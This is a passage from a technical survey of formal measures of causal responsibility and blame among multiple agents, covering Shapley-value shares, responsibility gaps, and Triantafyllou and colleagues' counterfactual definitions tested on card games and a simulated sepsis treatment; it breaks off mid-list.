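The NESS test identifies sufficient coalitions but doesn't measure how much responsibility each member bears. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), many researchers turned to the Shapley value for this because 1/(k+1) ignores how many minimal sets of changes would make a difference. The Shapley value takes every coalition into account.

For the election, the calculation goes as follows:

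1. Give each coalition S a value v(S). The value is 1 if its members' actual votes guarantee Mr B's victory even when everyone outside S votes against him, and 0 otherwise.
2. Imagine the voters joining a coalition one at a time, in some order. The voter who raises its value from 0 to 1 receives 1 for that order, and the rest receive 0.
3. Average each voter's receipts over all possible orders.

With n voters, the share of voter i is:

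- Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every coalition S that does not include i. |S| is the number of its members, and the factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly those members join before i.

After an 11–0 result, the sixth voter to join always makes the difference. Each of the eleven is sixth equally often, so each has a share of 1/11. After a 6–5 result, the coalition needs all six of Mr B's voters, so the last of them to join makes the difference, and each of the six has a share of 1/6. The five who voted against him never make a difference, so their share is 0.

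| Result | 1/(k+1) for each winning voter | Shapley share of each winning voter |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 8–3 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 1001–0 | 1/501 | 1/1001 |

Both methods give a voter more responsibility in the close race. But the Shapley shares always add up to 1, so here each winning voter gets 1 divided by the number of winning voters. The shares would not change if the rules had required a unanimous vote, even though each of the eleven voters would then have been pivotal. When everyone has the same role, the Shapley value does not distinguish substitutes from complements. Two people who act together get 1/2 each whether the event required both actions or only one. Participants in Engl's experiment, however, held people more responsible when both choices were needed.

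The Shapley value predicts blame better than 1/(k+1) when people have different roles. When all four players failed in Zultan and colleagues' dot-clicking game, participants blamed the indispensable C and D more than the substitutes A and B, a difference that 1/(k+1) does not predict. The Shapley shares are 5/12 each for C and D and 1/12 each for A and B, because C's failure alone loses the game, while A's failure loses it only if B also fails.

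### What a coalition could have prevented

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, approach the problem from the other side. A coalition is causally responsible for an event if its members could have prevented it by changing their strategies while everyone else kept to theirs, and no smaller part of the coalition could have done so. This is the but-for test applied to groups. After the 11–0 vote it takes six people to change the result, and after the 6–5 vote any one of the winning voters could. The Shapley shares are again 1/11 and 1/6, because a coalition's votes guarantee the victory exactly when the people outside it could not have prevented it. (For a 7–4 vote, Baier and colleagues print a share of 1/4 for each of the seven winning voters, but their shares must add up to 1, so it should be 1/7.)

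Each person's share of responsibility depends on how people would have responded to one another. Suppose three accident victims each need a different helper, and four bystanders arrive one after another. Only the first helps, so not everyone is saved. If the other three would have refused whatever the others did, two of them would have had to change their minds to save everyone, and each has a share of 1/3. Now suppose the fourth would have helped if the third had. The third could then have saved everyone by helping, and has a share of 2/3, while the second and fourth have 1/6 each.

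Baier and colleagues give Suzy and Billy equal responsibility for the broken bottle, even though only Suzy's rock hit it. They object to the contingency in which Billy throws and misses, because his miss is not a choice that any agent could make. Their position is consistent, but it loses the distinction between the two children that Halpern and Pearl worked hardest to capture.

Another measure, forward responsibility, depends only on what coalitions could guarantee at the start. Any six of the eleven voters can ensure that Mr B loses, so every voter has a forward responsibility of 1/11, including those who go on to vote against him. It measures power and gives little information about who contributed to the result.

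### Blame for failing to coordinate

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, by Friedenberg and Halpern, uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members in cases like that of the fishermen, who could have saved the fish by acting together but are each hardly to blame individually.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with what the group could have arranged, such as fines or sensors that record each catch. For every feasible arrangement, they multiply the reduction in the probability of the bad outcome by a factor that falls as the extra cost rises. The highest result is the group's blameworthiness. If the fishermen have no common language and cannot coordinate, even the group as a whole bears little blame.

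To divide this amount, they adopt three axioms:

- Efficiency: the individual amounts add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- Symmetry: renaming people changes nothing.
- Strong monotonicity: if a person adds at least as much to every coalition's blameworthiness in one situation as in another, that person's own blame is at least as high.

A theorem that Young proved in 1985 implies that only the Shapley value satisfies all three.

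In one of their examples, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill. A member votes no and the bill fails. She believed that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that n members working together could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points at a cost of 100n. Changing her own vote would have cost another 2,000. The group's blameworthiness is about 0.39 and hers is about 0.07. If changing her vote had cost only 500, hers would be 0.12 and the group's would stay the same. Even if she had voted yes, her blameworthiness would have been about 0.02, because she could still have helped to pressure the others.

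These figures are based on one member's beliefs. If each member is judged by their own beliefs, as Friedenberg and Halpern allow, the seven amounts need not add up to any particular total.

### Whether responsibility has a fixed total

Efficiency is the axiom that most clearly separates the Shapley value from 1/(k+1), and it is hard to avoid when there is a fixed sum to divide. If it took both rocks to break Ned's $100 bottle, Suzy and Billy would each pay $50 under the Shapley value. Friedenberg and Halpern report that Ferey and Dehez applied the value to court cases in which the damage one person does depends on what others did earlier, and that the results seem to fit some existing case law. Even where the victim may recover everything from one defendant, that defendant can try to recover part of the money from the others, and a court then has to decide how much each of them owes.

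Outside such cases the axiom is much harder to defend. The philosopher David Cooper compared a group's responsibility to the taste of a stew, which depends on how the ingredients combine rather than on a fixed amount from each. Braham and van Hees likewise note that Michael Zimmerman argued against treating moral responsibility as shares of a fixed sum. A fixed total also makes each person's share shrink as more people are needed. If ten people commit a crime that needs all ten, each has a share of 1/10. If the plan needed twenty, each share would be halved, even though each person would be just as necessary to the crime. The Shapley value is better for dividing a bill, but 1/(k+1) is a better measure of how much depended on one person.

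### Two cars on a slippery road

The total need not be 1 when chance is involved. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving cars approaching a junction in snow. They crash only if neither stops. If a car brakes, the probability that it fails to stop is 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. Neither car brakes, so they are certain to crash.

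The value of a coalition is now the probability of a crash when its members do what they actually did and everyone else does their best to prevent it:

| Cars that act as they actually did | What the others do | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Both | – | 1 |
| Car 1 | Car 2 brakes | 0.6 |
| Car 2 | Car 1 brakes | 0.2 |
| Neither | Both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

There are two orders in which the coalition can form. If car 1 joins first, it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6, and if it joins second, from 0.2 to 1. Each car's share is the average of its two contributions:

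- Car 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Car 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

Car 1 is more responsible because its brakes were more likely to work. The shares add up to 0.88, which is the avoidable part of the risk, since there would have been a 0.12 chance of a crash even if both cars had braked. Mu and Najib prove that the shares always add up to the avoidable risk, because the contributions in any order add up to the value of the full coalition minus that of the empty one. If both cars brake and crash anyway, neither is responsible.

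The assumption that outsiders do their best is questionable. Mu and Najib justify it by saying that, looking back, the agents would have preferred to avoid the outcome. But neither car could count on the other to brake, and neither braked. Given that car 1 didn't brake, braking would have cut car 2's risk of a crash by 0.4, from 1 to 0.6. Car 2's share is only 0.24 because the calculation also considers a case that didn't happen, in which car 1 brakes and car 2's brakes hardly matter.

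The amounts depend heavily on what we assume about cars outside the coalition. If they brake half the time, the shares are 0.36 and 0.16, and the total falls to 0.52. If they never brake, every coalition has a value of 1 and no car has any responsibility. Car 1 is more responsible both under the original assumption and when the other cars brake half the time, so the ranking is less sensitive to the assumption than the amounts are. The voting shares use the original assumption too, so everyone outside the coalition votes against Mr B, including people who had supported him. The calculation also grows quickly, since ten cars form 1,024 coalitions.

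### Preventing the event whatever the others do

A much stricter test holds an agent responsible only if, at some point, the agent had a way to prevent the event "no matter how the other agents act" (Jiang and Naumov 2025, *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*). Pivotality requires only that a different action by the agent would have prevented the event, given what the others actually did.

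No voter passes this test in a secret ballot, whether Mr B wins 11–0 or 6–5. This is unsurprising in the landslide, but in the close race each of his six voters was pivotal. They still fail the test because switching would not have guaranteed his defeat, since one of Mr G's supporters might have switched the other way. These six voters therefore have a degree of responsibility of 1 but no responsibility under this test.

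If the eleven vote openly and in turn, responsibility depends on the order. Any of Mr B's voters whose turn comes after all five votes for Mr G could have defeated Mr B immediately by voting for Mr G, and so is responsible. If the last vote goes to Mr G, nobody was in that position.

A responsibility gap exists when an event happens and no individual is responsible for it. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use the American rule for launching nuclear missiles as an example. The President must authorise the launch, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because any of them could have stopped the launch. If the President refuses to authorise it, nobody is responsible for the missiles staying in their silos, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch.

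Naumov and Tao prove that, if everyone knows all the earlier moves, a yes-or-no decision procedure has no gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship". Such a procedure always reaches a point at which one person could guarantee either answer. A dean who may decide a question alone or pass it to a committee is such a dictator. If the committee votes by secret majority, its members are never individually responsible, but the dean is responsible for whatever they decide. Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, by contrast, can assign little or no responsibility to someone who delegates.

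### Closing the gaps

Jiang and Naumov consider only responsibility for bad outcomes, and find many procedures that leave no responsibility gaps and are not dictatorships. Changing the order of decisions can be enough to close a gap. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume, and they choose three different colours without consulting one another. The judges disqualify them, and nobody is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses first and the men follow in turn, each man can match her, so both are responsible for a failure. If Ann chooses last, she can match either man, so she alone is responsible.

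The order of decisions does not always settle who is responsible. In many American states, a prisoner on death row can receive clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board decides first and refuses, the governor can do nothing, but the board could not have guaranteed clemency by agreeing, so nobody counts as responsible for the execution. Reversing the order only swaps their roles. The NESS test gives the more natural answer that the board is responsible, because its refusal alone was enough for the execution.

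Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, closes such gaps by making people responsible for the gap itself. If the board had supported clemency, either the prisoner would have received it or the governor would have been responsible for refusing. The board could therefore have prevented a refusal for which nobody was responsible, which makes it responsible for the gap. Shi proves that repeating this step enough times removes every gap.

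Checking a procedure for gaps is difficult because, for every combination of actions that ends badly, one must look for an agent who had an alternative that would have prevented the bad outcome however others later responded. Jiang and Naumov show that this problem is complete for Π₃, one level above Σ₂ in the hierarchy. Guaranteed prevention is most useful for designing procedures, when one wants to know beforehand whether someone will be responsible for a bad result. It is a poor test of who contributed to a result that has already happened, because voters who decided an election do not count as responsible under it.

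### Causing an event and failing to prevent it

Somebody can help cause an event without being able to prevent it, and the reverse is also possible. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) illustrates the difference with an example of an attempted murder. Two killers each put half a lethal dose into a drink. A waiter serves it, and a guard who could have stepped in does nothing. If the waiter had not served the drink, the second killer would have.

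The causal test identifies the smallest sets of moves that were enough for the outcome, then traces the earlier moves that made them possible. Under this test, doing nothing is never a cause. The strategic test checks whether a coalition could have prevented the outcome while everyone else kept to their strategies, which is a much weaker requirement than being able to prevent it whatever the others do.

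| Coalition | Caused the attempt | Could have prevented it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | yes | yes | yes |
| The waiter | yes | no | no |
| The guard | no | yes | no |

Under Engl's measure, which counts changes, the guard was pivotal and would have a responsibility of 1, while the waiter, whom the second killer would have replaced, would have 1/2. Karimian and colleagues separate the guard's failure to act from the waiter's contribution, a distinction that a single number cannot express. They do not divide responsibility between the two killers, and they think puzzles such as the bystander effect need to be settled before anyone can formalize such a division.

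## Pivotal actions in a sequence of decisions: the work of Triantafyllou and colleagues

When agents make a series of decisions, it is harder to say which action was pivotal, because changing an early action also changes what the other agents later see and do. The computer scientist Stelios Triantafyllou and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany have studied this problem since 2021. They first studied teams that perform badly on average, and then the causes of single outcomes.

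### Blame for a team's average performance

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) considers how to divide blame among agents who share a goal and can all see the full state of their environment. Each agent follows a policy, a rule for what to do in each state. The blame to be divided is the team's inefficiency, which is the gap between the reward the team could expect under the best policies and the reward it can expect under its actual ones.

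One of their conditions, performance monotonicity, is that an agent's blame must not rise if it switches to a policy that leaves the team at least as well off while everyone else's policy stays the same. Otherwise an agent could avoid blame by making the team do worse.

The Shapley value does not meet this condition. Suppose a project earns 10, but only if Eva and Max both work on it. Max can instead earn 1 by doing a small job alone. Eva stays idle in either case. If Max works on the project, the team earns nothing, and his Shapley share of the blame is 0.5. If he does the small job, the team earns 1, but his share rises to 4.5. His share rises because Eva could have earned the full 10 by joining him on the project, but could add nothing while he did the small job, so the calculation now splits the blame equally between them.

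Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no way of assigning blame can satisfy performance monotonicity together with three other conditions: that blame adds up to the whole inefficiency, that agents who contribute equally to it get equal blame, and that agents who contribute nothing get none. They propose a compromise called average participation. For every group of agents, it calculates the reward that the group could have added by choosing better policies while everyone else kept their own policies. It splits this amount equally among the members who could make a difference to at least one group, and averages over all the groups. Max's blame is then 2 if he works on the project and 1.5 if he does the small job.

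The drawback is that the method leaves some of the inefficiency unexplained. When Max works on the project, it assigns only 7 of the 10 units. It also guarantees only a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which compares policies that leave the same agents able to make a difference. A further condition is that an agent should not get more blame just because its policy, or anyone else's, is imperfectly known. Triantafyllou and colleagues name this condition after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

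### Turning a decision process into a causal model

In 2022, Triantafyllou and colleagues studied why a particular outcome occurs, such as a patient's death or a lost game, which average performance does not explain. They used the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which several agents act over a fixed number of steps. At each step, every agent receives its own observation of the current state and chooses an action. The current state and all the agents' actions determine the probabilities of the next state. An agent's choice depends only on its information state, which might include everything the agent remembers or only its latest observation.

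A Dec-POMDP gives the probability of each next state, but it does not determine what would have happened on one occasion if an agent had acted differently. To answer that, Triantafyllou and colleagues turn it into a structural causal model by moving all the chance into background variables. Each equation has its own noise variable, U:

- state = function of the previous state, everyone's previous actions, and U
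- agent's observation = function of the state and U
- agent's information state = function of its previous information state, its previous action, its new observation, and U
- agent's action = function of its information state and U

The context now consists of all the noise. To see what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, one intervenes on its action and keeps the noise the same. The new action can change the next state, which can change what the agents observe, what they know and what they do next.

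Different sets of equations can fit the same probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened. Suppose a patient has an even chance of survival under either of two treatments. In one model, a single coin toss decides whether the patient survives, regardless of treatment, so a patient who died would also have died under the other treatment. In another, heads means survival under the first treatment and death under the second, and tails means the reverse, so a patient who died would have survived under the other treatment. Both models give the same survival rates, so data on those rates can't show which is correct. For their experiments, Triantafyllou and colleagues used Gumbel-Max models, which rule out the second model. In Gumbel-Max models, a different action can change the result only to one that the action makes more likely relative to the actual result. They also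 assumed that the noise was known.

Although the model contains states and observations, only actions can be causes or form part of a contingency.

### The persistent assassin and the bodyguard

Triantafyllou and colleagues use two poisoning stories to argue that the existing definitions of cause go wrong when later actions respond to earlier ones.

In one example, an assassin can reach a victim's table twice before dinner. His policy is to poison the water unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it on his first visit and leaves it alone on his second, and the victim dies.

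The first poisoning was not pivotal, because without it the assassin would have poisoned the water on his second visit. To save the victim, one must keep him from poisoning the water on either visit. The but-for definition, extended to sets of actions, therefore gives a joint cause consisting of poisoning the water on the first visit and *not* poisoning it on the second. Triantafyllou and colleagues find it counterintuitive to count his restraint as part of the cause of death. The intervention on the second visit would prevent a poisoning that never took place. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this problem by holding the second decision at its actual value, "do not poison". The victim would then have survived without the first poisoning, which is therefore a cause by itself.

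In the other story, a bodyguard can put an antidote into the victim's water or wine. An assassin sees which drink the bodyguard chooses and always poisons the other one. The antidote works only if it is in the same drink as the poison. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

Here the but-for test gives the expected answer. The assassin was pivotal, because poison in the water would have done no harm, and the bodyguard was not. But under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause as well. If we freeze the assassin's action, so that the poison stays in the wine, moving the antidote to the wine saves the victim. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, since the assassin would simply have poisoned the water instead. (Ranking situations by how normal they are does not help,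 because the definition then finds no cause at all, not even the poisoning.)

| Story | But-for definition | Modified Halpern–Pearl definition | 2022 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent assassin | First poisoning together with later restraint | First poisoning | First poisoning |
| Bodyguard and antidote | Poison in the wine | Poison in the wine; separately, antidote in the water | Poison in the wine |

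The dispute over the bodyguard is partly about a principle that Halpern uses to defend his definition: "only what happens in the actual situation should matter." The assassin actually put the poison in the wine, so Halpern can freeze that action. Triantafyllou and colleagues reply that he put it there only because the antidote was in the water. On their reading, the actual situation includes the conditions under which an agent decided, and those conditions no longer hold once the antidote is moved.

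Triantafyllou and colleagues require an action's conditions to stay the same if it is to count as a cause, but not if it is only held fixed as part of a contingency. Their reason comes from the case of the persistent assassin, whose restraint on the second visit also happened only because of his earlier action. If a contingency could contain only actions whose conditions stay the same, the death would have no cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

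### The two properties and the new definition

They turn these judgments into two properties that a definition of cause should have:

- Counterfactual Eligibility: an action can be part of a cause only if the agent who took it would have had the same information state in the counterfactual situation that shows it to be a cause.
- Actual Cause-Witness Minimality: if some actions are a cause under a contingency, no smaller selection from the actions in the cause and the contingency together may also provide a cause with its contingency.

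The but-for definition lacks Counterfactual Eligibility, because on the second visit the persistent assassin would have found clean water instead of poisoned. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition lacks Actual Cause-Witness Minimality, because it requires the cause to be minimal but not the contingency. The bodyguard's action can therefore count as a cause with the help of the assassin's, which was already enough by itself.

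The 2022 definition has both properties. A set of actions A is a cause of an event, under a contingency that changes or fixes the actions in W, if:

- AC1: A and W together are a but-for cause of the event. That is, some choice of alternative values for all of these actions would have prevented it, and no smaller set of them could have done so.
- AC2: for every action in A, the agent's information state is the same in the actual situation and in the counterfactual one.
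- AC3: for every action in W, the agent's information state differs between the two.

In practice, one finds a minimal set of actions that, if changed, could have prevented the event, then sorts them by whether the agents would still have had the same information when they acted. For the persistent assassin, the set contains both of his decisions. His information on the first visit is unchanged, so the poisoning is the cause, while his second decision goes into the contingency. In the bodyguard example, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so a set that also contains the bodyguard's action is not minimal, and the bodyguard's action is excluded.

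### From causes to an agent's degree of responsibility

An agent may have taken several actions, so Triantafyllou and colleagues need a measure of responsibility for agents as well as for actions. They start with the version of Chockler and Halpern's measure that Alechina and colleagues used for team plans. An agent's responsibility is the largest value of m/k, where m is the number of the agent's own actions in a cause and k is the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency.

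This gives the odd result that an agent appears less responsible the more determined he is to repeat a mistake. If the assassin would have made only one attempt, the poisoning needs no contingency, so k is 1 and his degree of responsibility is 1. Because he would have tried again, k also includes his second decision, and his degree falls to 1/2. If he had ten further chances and would have used any of them, it would be 1/11.

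To prevent this, they stop counting an agent's own actions in the contingency. They also take an average over all the ways of showing that something was a cause, instead of using only the best one. They call each of these ways a cause-witness pair. It consists of a cause, alternative values for the actions in it, and a contingency. For pair c, let m_c be the number of the agent's actions in the cause and w_c the number of its actions in the contingency. The degree of responsibility is:

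- Σ b_c × (m_c/k_c) / Σ b_c, where k_c = |A| + |W| − w_c

The weights b_c are at least 0, and at least one must be positive. The persistent assassin example has only one pair, with one action in the cause and one in the contingency. Both actions are his, so k_c is 2 − 1 = 1, and his degree is 1 whether or not he would have tried again. This reflects the same idea as performance monotonicity, that an agent should not be able to lower its responsibility by planning more mistakes.

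Different weights give different measures. One can give weight to one pair per cause, one pair per combination of a cause and alternative actions, or every pair. One can also weight each pair by how much it would have improved the result.

### The Goofspiel experiment

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Each of four players holds cards numbered 1 to N, and the prizes come from a shuffled deck with the same numbers. In each round, the players see one prize card and then each reveal one of their own cards at the same time. The team with the higher total wins points equal to the prize, and neither team scores if they tie. After N rounds, the team with more points wins.

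The two players on one team are the agents, Ag0 and Ag1, and both follow fixed rules. Ag0 tries to match the prize. Ag1 plays its highest card if the prize is high enough relative to the average card in its hand, and its lowest card otherwise. When the opponents are ahead, they choose at random from their cards that are no higher than the prize. Otherwise, they choose at random from those that are no lower. If they have no such card, they play any card. A player's information state contains its remaining cards, the current prize, and whether its team is ahead.

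In one simple game with N = 5, the prizes came up in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Every player matched every prize, so the game ended in a 0–0 draw. Triantafyllou and colleagues searched for all the changes to the two agents' actions that would have led them to win, limiting each cause and its contingency to a combined total of four actions, and found 19 cause-witness pairs.

Some of the causes are surprising. If Ag0 had played 1 or 2 instead of 5 in the first round, the team would have won the game without any other intervention. The team would have lost the first prize, but the opponents would have been ahead and followed a different rule, and the team would have finished one point in front. Ag1's first card was also a cause, but only under a contingency that changed a later card as well.

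The pairs give the following degrees of responsibility:

| Measure | Ag0 | Ag1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest m/k | 1 | 0.50 |
| Average with one pair for each cause | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Average with one pair for each cause and set of alternative actions | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Average over all 19 pairs | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Average over all 19 pairs, weighted by improvement | 0.29 | 0.66 |

The largest m/k reflects that only Ag0 was pivotal. The averages shift responsibility towards Ag1 because there were more ways to win by changing Ag1's first card. Triantafyllou and colleagues defend this by arguing, like Baier and colleagues, that taking part in many causes is evidence of power over the outcome. But the averages also include a 0 for each cause in which an agent played no part. Giving Ag1 more ways to rescue the game would therefore lower Ag0's responsibility, even if Ag0's options stayed the same.

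Triantafyllou and colleagues then simulated 50 games for each N from 4 to 8, using only games that the agents lost or drew. With N = 6, the agents take 12 actions in total. In at least half of these games, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition included two or more ineligible actions in a cause, and the but-for definition included three or more. In the simple five-card game, for example, one cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition includes the 3 that Ag0 played in the third round. Ag0 chose it from a hand of 1, 2 and 3, but in the counterfactual game it would have chosen from 2, 3 and 4.

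The but-for definition always satisfies Actual Cause-Witness Minimality. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition violated it for four or more causes in most of the six-card games, most of which had at least 13 causes in all. Requiring each contingency to be minimal removed many of these violations, but not all.

To find out how much these violations affect degrees of responsibility, Triantafyllou and colleagues moved ineligible actions from the cause to the contingency, deleted pairs that were not minimal, and recalculated the degrees. The largest change in any game, summed over the two agents, was between 50% and 112%, depending on the measure. The highest possible total is 200%, because each agent's degree can change by up to 100%. The largest-m/k measure was most sensitive to ineligible actions. Deleting pairs that were not minimal changed its result in only one of the 250 games.

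The experiment therefore shows that the choice of definition can make a large difference in an ordinary game. It is not evidence that the new definition is right, because a "violation" here only means disagreement with one of the two properties.

### Testing the properties on other stories

The case for the properties rests on intuitions about a few stories. In *Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility Attribution in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, a summary of his work, Triantafyllou (2023) wrote that he hoped to run a user study to check his intuitions. His list of *Publications*, with entries up to 2024, does not include such a study. In *Strategic and counterfactual reasoning in AI-assisted decision making*, Tsirtsis (2025) asked people how responsible a human and an AI agent were after working together over several steps, but he used the answers to test his own model,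 which is based on simulating what else could have happened.

Small changes to the poisoning stories cast doubt on both properties. Suppose two assassins, one after the other, each put a fatal dose in the same glass, and the second would have done so whatever he found there. If he does not look, the two poisonings are a joint cause, and each assassin has a degree of 1/2. If he does look, he sees the first dose. His information state would have been different without it, so his action becomes part of the contingency instead of the cause. The first assassin's degree is still 1/2, but the second's falls to 0, even though seeing the dose made no difference to his choice. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, both have a degree of 1/2 whether or not the second looks, which is closer to the way courts treat two acts that were each enough to cause a harm.

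A better test might be whether the agent would have *acted* differently, not just whether he would have known something different. The second assassin would still have poisoned the glass without the first dose, so his action would remain part of the cause. The persistent assassin would have poisoned the water on his second visit instead of leaving it alone, so that decision would remain in the contingency, as Triantafyllou and colleagues want.

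If an agent remembers all its past actions, changing one of them changes its information state at every later step. Under Counterfactual Eligibility, two of that agent's actions can then never belong to the same cause, so m, which is meant to reflect how much the agent took part, cannot exceed 1. In the five-card game, players know only which cards they have left, but there too no cause contains two cards from the same player.

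Actual Cause-Witness Minimality can exclude the wrong person from the causes. Suppose one assassin poisons a glass, and a second would have poisoned it if the first had not. The second assassin sees the poisoned glass and does nothing, although he could have saved the victim by knocking it over. His inaction is therefore a cause that needs no contingency. The first assassin's poisoning could be a cause only under the contingency that the second does nothing, but that combination is not minimal because the second assassin's inaction is already a cause on its own. As a result, the poisoner's degree of responsibility is 0 and the second assassin's is 1. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition counts both the poisoning and the inaction as causes.

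The property can also fail at its main purpose, which is to exclude people who had no control over the outcome. Suppose the bodyguard faces two assassins instead of one opponent. The first poisons the wine if the antidote is in the water, and the second poisons the water if the antidote is in the wine. The bodyguard chooses the water, and the victim dies from the wine. The bodyguard is as powerless as before, but the victim would have lived if the bodyguard had chosen the wine and the second assassin had held back. Neither change alone would have been enough, so the bodyguard's choice is now a cause with a degree of 1/2.

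A similar problem affects the example that opens the 2022 paper. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, an assassin poisons the coffee only because he has seen the antidote, and the victim survives. Halpern had noted that his definitions make the antidote a cause of survival, although nobody would have poisoned the coffee without it. The new definition gives the same answer, because the victim would have died if there had been no antidote and the assassin had poisoned the coffee anyway. The assassin's action belongs in the contingency because he would have seen something different without the antidote. Avoiding this result would still require excluding abnormal situations.

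Restricting contingencies to actions also has a drawback. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) restate the definition for use in a faster search in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*. They begin with Suzy and Billy, and suggest thinking of Suzy as a car's autopilot and Billy as the driver who oversees it. If the two throw at the same time and Suzy's rock arrives first, their throws form a joint cause, and each has a degree of 1/2. This is because a contingency can't fix the fact that Billy's rock missed, which is not an action.

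### Why a backup and a switch look alike

The analysis in *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) helps explain why these cases are so difficult, although it does not discuss the work of Triantafyllou and colleagues. Lee and Bareinboim consider a switch that sends current through one of two circuits, either of which makes a lamp flash. Intuitively, the position of the switch does not cause the flash, since the lamp flashes either way. The case of the bodyguard facing two assassins is similar, because his choice decides only which of them will act.

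The persistent assassin's first poisoning seems quite different from the switch, but a model that records only the decisions and the death gives it the same structure. In both cases, the alternative action sets off a backup that produces the same result. Lee and Bareinboim point out that any definition that rejects the switch as a cause must also reject the first poisoning in such a simple model. Their own definition rejects both. For instance, if Billy would throw only on seeing that Suzy had not, their definition does not count Suzy's throw as a cause unless the modeller adds more detail.

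Lee and Bareinboim let a contingency include only variables that would have kept their actual values if the candidate cause had been different. Triantafyllou and colleagues have the opposite rule, and let it include only actions whose agents would have known something different. But both require the cause and the contingency to be minimal together. Lee and Bareinboim use this requirement to exclude the man who loaded a gun that nobody fired, which gives Actual Cause-Witness Minimality some independent support.

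They suggest two ways to make Suzy's throw a cause again. The modeller can record in the outcome whose rock broke the bottle, or treat Billy's decision not to throw as a voluntary act and hold it fixed. The second idea comes from the legal doctrine of *novus actus interveniens*, under which someone else's voluntary act can break the chain of causation. Holding the persistent assassin's second decision fixed would likewise make his first poisoning a cause. But in the bodyguard's story, holding the assassin's choice fixed would keep the poison in the wine and make the bodyguard's choice a cause again, which Triantafyllou and colleagues wanted to avoid.

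The causal test proposed by Karimian and colleagues traces an event back through the moves that led to it. It avoids the difficulty because it doesn't depend on what anyone would have done instead. In the persistent assassin's story, it identifies the first poisoning as the cause. In the bodyguard's, it identifies the poison in the wine but not the antidote in the water, since poisoned wine would have been just as deadly before the bodyguard did anything. Doing nothing is never a cause under this test, so the blame falls on the man who poisoned the glass, not the one who failed to knock it over. However, if two assassins poison the same glass, the test leaves out the second, since the first dose had already made the drink deadly.

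### Effects that pass through other agents

In the later paper *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) measure how much of an action's effect comes from the way other agents respond to it. They give the example of an AI system that recommends treatments to a clinician, who can override it. A different recommendation might have saved a patient only because it would have prompted the clinician to override it, not because the treatment was better. They suggest that measures of responsibility could take account of causes that work through other agents in this way.

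A further paper by the group, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), splits the total effect of changing an action into two parts:

- total effect = effect through later decisions − reverse effect through the state

The effect through later decisions is how much the outcome would change if the original action stayed the same but all the agents acted afterwards as they would have if it had changed. The reverse effect through the state is how much the outcome would change if, starting from the fully changed situation, the action's influence on the state were undone but the agents kept their new decisions.

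In a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a patient's treatment failed after a clinician followed an AI's recommendation at step 10. If the clinician had overridden it and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. About 46% of this effect came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the other 54% from the change in the patient's condition.

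The same calculation describes the bodyguard's position more clearly than a verdict of "cause" or "not a cause" does. Moving the antidote to the wine would have had no total effect, because the victim would have died anyway. But if the assassin had responded to the move while the antidote stayed in the water, the poison and the antidote would both have been in the water, and the victim would have lived. The effect through the assassin's decision is therefore −1, a fall of 1 in the probability of death. The reverse effect through the state is also −1, because moving the antidote back to the water would have saved a victim whose water was now poisoned. The total effect is the first minus the second, −1 − (−1) = 0. The bodyguard's choice affected what happened at each stage, but the assassin's response cancelled its effect on whether the victim died.

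## Finding the pivotal step in practice

To check whether an action was pivotal, you need to know the equations that connect each step to the next and the noise that decided every chance event, and you need enough computing time to try the alternatives. All of this is available in a story about two assassins. In a simulated card game, the equations and the noise are known, but there are a vast number of alternatives to try. In a hospital, the noise is also unknown.

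### Searching the alternative histories

In a game of ten-card Euchre, two agents take 20 actions between them. There are 6,195 ways to choose up to four of these actions to change, not counting the choice of which cards to play instead. Testing each combination requires replaying the rest of the game. Triantafyllou and Radanovic report that trying every combination for a single game can take more than 10 billion simulated steps.

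Their 2023 method arranges the combinations in a tree. Each path down the tree builds one set of changes:

1. Choose the time of the first change.
2. Choose the agent whose action will change.
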